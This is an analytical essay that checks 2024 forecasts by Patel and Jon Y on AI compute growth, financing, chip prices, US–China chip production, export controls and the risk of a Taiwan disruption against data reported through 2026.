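The timing of recent progress also poses a problem for forecasts based on chip counts. Growth in new compute slowed after 2023, but the best score on Epoch AI's index began to rise faster around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to 15. The change roughly coincides with the spread of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The date of the change is uncertain by more than a year, but a line that changes slope fits better than a single straight line in 90% of Epoch AI's resampled datasets.

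Raw FLOP can also understate what hardware can do. A model working as an agent on long, multi-step tasks needs fast memory and fast links between chips as well as arithmetic. Epoch AI built an index that includes all three, and its *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Forecasters who count chips can correct for this by also measuring memory and link speed, but they can't detect better training methods by inspecting hardware.

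However, algorithmic progress itself depends on compute. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs, and much of that work was a search for better methods. Patel made the same point in 2024 when advising an imaginary new lab: "Your GPUs per researcher is your research velocity." Kaplan emphasizes algorithms but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

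Some methods also help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, improves efficiency 10- to 50-fold in large training runs, according to Epoch AI. In small runs, methods of this kind had little effect or even did harm. And a method has to suit the hardware. Patel gave the example of a design that needs 30% less compute but can use only half of a chip's speed, which makes it useless in practice.

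Computing power may also take time to affect AI progress. The chips Nvidia sold in the 2023 surge took months to install, and researchers then needed time to run experiments on them. That surge may partly explain the faster progress of 2024 and 2025. If so, the slower growth since the surge has not yet affected the models.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model how a slowdown in compute would affect AI progress. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI can complete about half the time. They assume that investment in compute also produces better algorithms, and note that compute and time horizons both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. From this they derive that time horizons grow in proportion to compute, so a slowdown in compute would also slow progress.

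The model's conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions, which rule out AI improving its own software without more chips. It is also unclear whether growth was constant, since Epoch AI finds that time horizons began growing about 40% faster in October 2024. Still, the model shows why Kaplan's small training runs don't make chip counts useless. All the compute a developer has for research is a better quantity to forecast than the size of its next training run.

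### Who pays for the next model?

Patel and Jon Y agreed in 2024 that the chip industry could supply the compute, but disagreed about the money. Patel said that near-term revenue "doesn't matter" because it arrives too late. A cluster built in 2023 trains a model in 2024, which earns money in 2025 and 2026. By then the developer has already raised funds for something bigger by showing investors the new model. Patel also argued that large technology companies would keep spending, in what he called Pascal's wager, because their leaders feared falling behind more than wasting money.

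Jon Y replied that it couldn't last "unless there's money coming in somewhere". He said AI would have to become a market the size of smartphones, and chipmakers would need to see the money before committing to capacity for 2026 and 2027. He added that none of this would hold if GPT-5 failed to impress.

GPT-5 disappointed many users, and within days OpenAI brought back an older model for paying customers. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index, only one point more than o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The investment continued anyway. Developers had moved to smaller and more frequent releases instead of the one large advance every few years that Jon Y had pictured, so each release mattered much less.

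Patel was right that investors would fund the build-out, but wrong about when. He expected OpenAI to raise $50 billion to $100 billion in late 2024 or early 2025. OpenAI announced a $40 billion round in March 2025 and did not announce a $110 billion round until early 2026. Between the two, by Patel's account, suppliers refused for about four months to sign deals with OpenAI because they doubted it could pay, and shares in Oracle and CoreWeave, two of its cloud providers, fell. The new funding ended the panic. Investors' money could substitute for revenue, but the build-out was more fragile than Patel had suggested.

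Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI. That is less than a quarter of the $200 billion a year that the host gave for Apple in 2024, when Jon Y made his comparison with smartphones. But the revenue came soon enough that investors' willingness to keep paying without it was not tested.

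Patel now uses revenue as an input to his forecasts. In March 2026 he assumed that Anthropic would add $60 billion of revenue over ten months. Serving those customers would take about $40 billion of compute, or four more gigawatts at a rental price of $10 billion per gigawatt per year. He expected Anthropic to reach five or six gigawatts in total by the end of the year. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, enough to rent about four gigawatts for those three months at Patel's price.

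Jon Y's worry remains because spending has grown along with revenue. In 2024, Patel was reassured that profitable companies were paying for the boom without much debt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by mid-2026, the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Epoch AI nevertheless concluded in August, from a case study of Anthropic, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

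Chip rental prices are another test of demand, and Patel's 2024 forecast of them was wrong. Renting an H100 cost $3 or $4 an hour in 2023. By October 2024, a six-month lease cost $2.15 an hour or less, not far above the $1.70 an hour that Patel estimated an owner paid, including financing. He expected the cost of compute to "continue to tank". Instead, the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and Patel reported that some AI labs had signed two- or three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour.

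Patel explains that he and others had priced old chips by comparing them with new ones. If Nvidia could make unlimited numbers of its latest chips, an H100 would be worth about $1 an hour in 2026 and 70 cents in 2027, because the newer chips do so much more for the money. But new chips are scarce, so the rent depends on what an H100 can earn. Better algorithms have made the H100 more valuable, because it can produce more text with GPT-5.4 than it could with GPT-4, and customers will pay more for the better model's text.

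## Forecasting the balance between the United States and China

Patel argued in 2024 that China could build power plants, substations and buildings quickly but lacked advanced chips, while American companies could get the chips but struggled to find enough power for them in one place. He thought China could build a gigawatt data centre near the Three Gorges Dam in six months.

Patel also thought China's chip shortage mattered less than it seemed, because the size of a training run depends on how many chips one developer can gather. The American supply was much larger, but several rival companies shared it. Each year China was legally importing more than a million H20s, a version of Nvidia's Hopper chip that complied with American export rules. He estimated that it also had 600,000 Ascend 910B chips from Huawei. If Beijing pooled its chips, he concluded, China could match any single American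 lab, with a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP model by 2026.

On paper, even the Huawei chips would have been enough. Patel rated each at about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, so at 30% use:

600,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.3 ≈ 7.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second

10<sup>27</sup> ÷ (7.2 × 10<sup>19</sup>) ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 160 days

### Why the pooled model never came

No Chinese developer is known to have trained a model using 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking used about 1/240 of that amount, and the largest known American training run, for Grok 4, used half.

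Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and that this was roughly a third of the country's total. The total was therefore about 2 million, slightly more than OpenAI's 1.7 million. Patel's arithmetic was right, but his forecast was conditional on Beijing pooling the chips, which it never did. He had said in 2024 that China showed no sign of doing so yet, though he bet that it would centralise sooner than the West if AI proved as important as he believed.

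Patel and Jon Y had discussed possible problems with centralising China's AI chips. Jon Y expected the government to put "an idiot bureaucrat" in charge, creating a single point of failure, and thought one giant site would attract sabotage. Patel worried that centralisation would crush companies like DeepSeek, which was doing well without obvious state direction, and that fewer teams would try fewer ideas. Combining Nvidia and Huawei chips would also have been a technical obstacle, as Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable".

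The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, still argues that China could catch up or even lead by concentrating its compute better than America does. But catching up this way gets harder as the leading American labs grow. OpenAI alone had about as much compute as all of China at the end of 2025, so a Chinese project would have needed nearly every chip in the country to match it.

The largest Chinese sites are also much smaller than Patel thought possible. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They estimated the buildings' capacity from the cooling equipment in satellite images, and looked for water vapour and moving fans to tell which buildings were running. They estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's sales four months before each building opened.

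Cottier and Bye estimated Horinger's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of their figure for xAI's Colossus 2, or 5% of the 1.5 million that Epoch AI gives for Colossus 2 elsewhere. They searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Construction there was slow by Patel's standard. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reports that land clearing began in October 2023 and the first building opened in June 2025. It estimates that a building takes about two years from the start of work on its shell to full operation. But Huawei had little reason to hurry if it lacked chips to put inside, so this pace doesn't show how fast China could build in an emergency.

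Electricity is still China's strong point, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that China's power construction could help it narrow the gap. But its less efficient chips offset part of that advantage. Horinger's hardware draws about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent, roughly 2.5 times as much as Colossus 2's. Scarce power also has not stopped American companies from building sites of about a gigawatt.

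Patel also warned that outsiders might not notice a large Chinese data centre, because Beijing could shut a five-gigawatt aluminium smelter and use its power for AI. A satellite search could miss such a site, but it would still need chips, so an estimate of China's chip supply gives an upper limit on the compute China could be hiding.

### How many AI chips China makes

Patel's 2024 estimate started from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. He believed it could process 25,000 to 35,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, each with 50 to 80 good chips:

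25,000 × 50 = 1.25 million chips a month

35,000 × 80 = 2.8 million chips a month

This makes 15 to 34 million a year, but he put China's actual output of AI chips at less than a million.

Patel's upper figure was probably too high. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* gives the size of an Ascend die, a single piece of processor silicon, as about 665 square millimetres. A standard wafer has room for only about 80 of them, so Patel's figure would require every die to work, and he called the yield bad. SMIC has no EUV tools, so it has to make fine patterns through repeated exposures with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and each extra step can add defects.

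With 1,000 steps, as in Jon Y's example, a success rate of 99.9% per step leaves 37% of the dies working, or about 30 per wafer, while 99.95% leaves 61%. At 30 working dies per wafer, SMIC would make 9 to 13 million a year. Huawei's newer chip, the 910C, uses two dies, so that would still be enough for 4.5 to 6.3 million chips, which means poor yield explains only part of the gap.

Phones explain much of the rest, because Huawei needed the same wafers for its handsets. Patel said Huawei had sold 60 million phones with a SMIC-made processor in one year. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) adds that phone processors made better business sense for SMIC because their smaller dies have higher yields.

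They estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Patel had predicted more than a million 910Bs for 2025. Huawei shipped fewer chips than that, but 653,000 of them were 910Cs, which have two dies each, so it used about 1.5 million dies. Some of these came from TSMC, from which Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies in violation of export controls. Without them, it would have made far fewer chips in both years.

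By 2025 memory had become the bottleneck. China had stockpiled 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and enforcement of Washington's HBM controls. Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out, leaving Huawei dependent on CXMT, China's main memory maker. They predicted that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends, and that Huawei would make fewer chips that year than in 2025 unless it could smuggle in more memory.

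Instead, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output will nearly double in 2026, to 1.5 million:

| Source of memory | Ascends in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory instead of HBM | 750,000 |
| Old stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The forecast for Chinese HBM was nearly right, but Huawei designed a chip, the 950PR, that does not use HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory and dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei uses the 950PR to read the user's input, the part of a model's work that depends least on memory speed, and saves its HBM for chips that generate the output.

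The 1.5 million chips have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the computing power Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship. Each Ascend is also much slower than a new Nvidia chip.

### Have export controls worked?

Patel argued in 2024 that the United States was cutting China off from the chip supply chain one or two pieces at a time, which gave China time to make each missing piece itself. He thought Washington should either cut off everything at once or "chill out". He pointed out that China had recently provided about 48% of ASML's revenue, and that the rules restricted particular SMIC sites rather than the whole company. SMIC could therefore import tools to Beijing for 28 nm chips, he said, and use them to make 5 nm chips. He concluded that China could build better chips than those Nvidia was allowed to sell it.

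Jon Y doubted that any version of the restrictions would work, but his test was demanding. He counted them as successful only if China's industry stopped advancing, which he considered "basically impossible" because engineers find other techniques to make up for a missing tool.

Defenders of the controls want only for China to have much less compute than America while AI is advancing quickly, and by that test they have a good case. Some of the strongest evidence comes from Patel's own firm, where Patel and colleagues calculated in 2025 that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM, and concluded that controls had been effective. They also noticed that Beijing's negotiators had asked Washington to relax controls on HBM but not on lithography tools, which suggests that the memory controls hurt China most.

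IFP, a Washington think tank, disputes the argument that restrictions merely create customers for Huawei. It argues that Beijing would protect Huawei's market anyway, and that Huawei can't meet demand because controls on manufacturing equipment prevent it from producing chips at scale. Developments in 2026 support both points. TrendForce (2026) reports that the government encouraged companies to buy Chinese chips, which were on track to take nearly 90% of the country's high-end AI chip market. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad.

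The distribution of chips also fits the defenders' case. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an October 2026 analysis of customs records, which found that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in America and about 10% in China, including China's own production. Export controls are not the only cause of this gap, because Chinese companies also spend less. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. But the unmet demand for Huawei's chips in China shows that money was not the only limit.

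Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, estimates this remote access at a million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than Huawei's entire output that year, and projects 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A month after that forecast, the United States moved to restrict the practice. Since 19 November, companies have needed licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). The Business Times (November 2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. How strictly the United States will enforce the rule is not yet clear.

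Patel's warning that China would learn to replace what it couldn't buy is also coming true, though more slowly than he implied. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but had to return to Nvidia's, even though Huawei sent engineers to help. In December 2026, TechNode reported that, according to DeepSeek, Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Serving a finished model is easier than training one, but Chinese chips may now be capable of training large models too. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If the claim is true, Meituan's cluster had half as many chips as the largest American cluster in 2024.

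The export controls have limited the amount of compute in China but sped up China's search for substitutes. Whether that tradeoff was worthwhile depends partly on how soon AI becomes powerful enough for the difference in compute to be decisive.

### Fast progress and slow progress

In March 2026 the podcast's host summed up Patel's view as "fast timelines, the US wins; long timelines, China wins". Patel broadly agreed, but added that the US could win without human-level AI.

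If progress is fast, American labs earn money from their models and spend it on more chips, while Chinese companies lack the compute to serve customers on the same scale. Patel also expected it to become harder for Chinese labs to train on the outputs of American models, because American labs increasingly sell finished work, such as a completed programming task, and hide the reasoning that produced it. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts America's compute advantage at nine to one and argues that it will matter more as AI improves, because a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and AI workers.

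If progress is slow, the American data centres may earn poor returns, and China gains time to build its own complete supply chain. Patel was confident that China would make its own DUV tools by 2030, perhaps 100 a year. He expected China to have working EUV tools by then but not to mass-produce them, since ASML needed five to seven years to go from a working tool to mass production.

Epoch AI's projections suggest that Huawei would not catch up with Nvidia until well after 2030. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Nvidia would produce about 200 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028. Over those two years, Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM shrinks from 73-fold to 11-fold, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. In an optimistic case for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, at most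 18% of Nvidia's projected output for 2028.

America's lead in models is much smaller than its lead in chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year, even though America would keep far more compute. In November 2026, Freedom Frequency's *America and China* estimated that American labs were still six to nine months ahead, with about seven times the compute. RAND was too optimistic about China's models but right that the capability gap could be small despite a large compute gap. The fast scenario will favour America as strongly as Patel expects only if extra compute produces a longer lead than it has so far.

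Patel was cautious about the slow scenario. His firm tracks fabs, tools and building sites, which lets it forecast supply only a few years ahead. By 2035, he said, "your error bars get so large it's hard to make an estimate". He therefore bases his claim that China would win a long race on the country's engineers, money and determination rather than on a count of machines.

### If Taiwan's fabs stopped

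The loss of Taiwan's fabs could overturn all of these forecasts. Patel estimates that yearly additions of AI computing power at the end of the decade would fall from hundreds of gigawatts to 10 or 20, using chips made by Intel and Samsung. Existing data centres would keep running, but growth would nearly stop.

Flying TSMC's engineers to safety would not restore production quickly, because they would have to rebuild decades' worth of fabs somewhere else, such as Arizona, with tools that contain Taiwanese chips. The damage would extend far beyond AI. Patel said in 2024 that a car contains more than 2,000 chips, and that Taiwan makes about 80% of the world's chips at 28 nm, an older node used for microcontrollers and screens.

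It's unclear whether the United States or China would suffer more from a disruption in Taiwan. Patel thinks China would be left with the more complete chip supply chain. But Epoch AI traced chips through the wider economy, modelled a Taiwan shock, and estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States.

Supply-chain data can show the size of this loss but not its probability, which depends on decisions in Beijing, Taipei and Washington. That probability matters a great deal to a forecast for 2030, because a 2% chance each year means about an 8% chance over four years, while a 10% chance each year means 34%.

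Smaller political decisions can also upset a forecast. In December 2025, President Trump reversed course and allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese companies had to wait several months before they could order it, and then could do so only for specific institutions and uses. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An analyst who had counted every machine at SMIC and CXMT would still have had to guess whether those chips would arrive. In August 2026, TrendForce considered successful shipments "highly uncertain".
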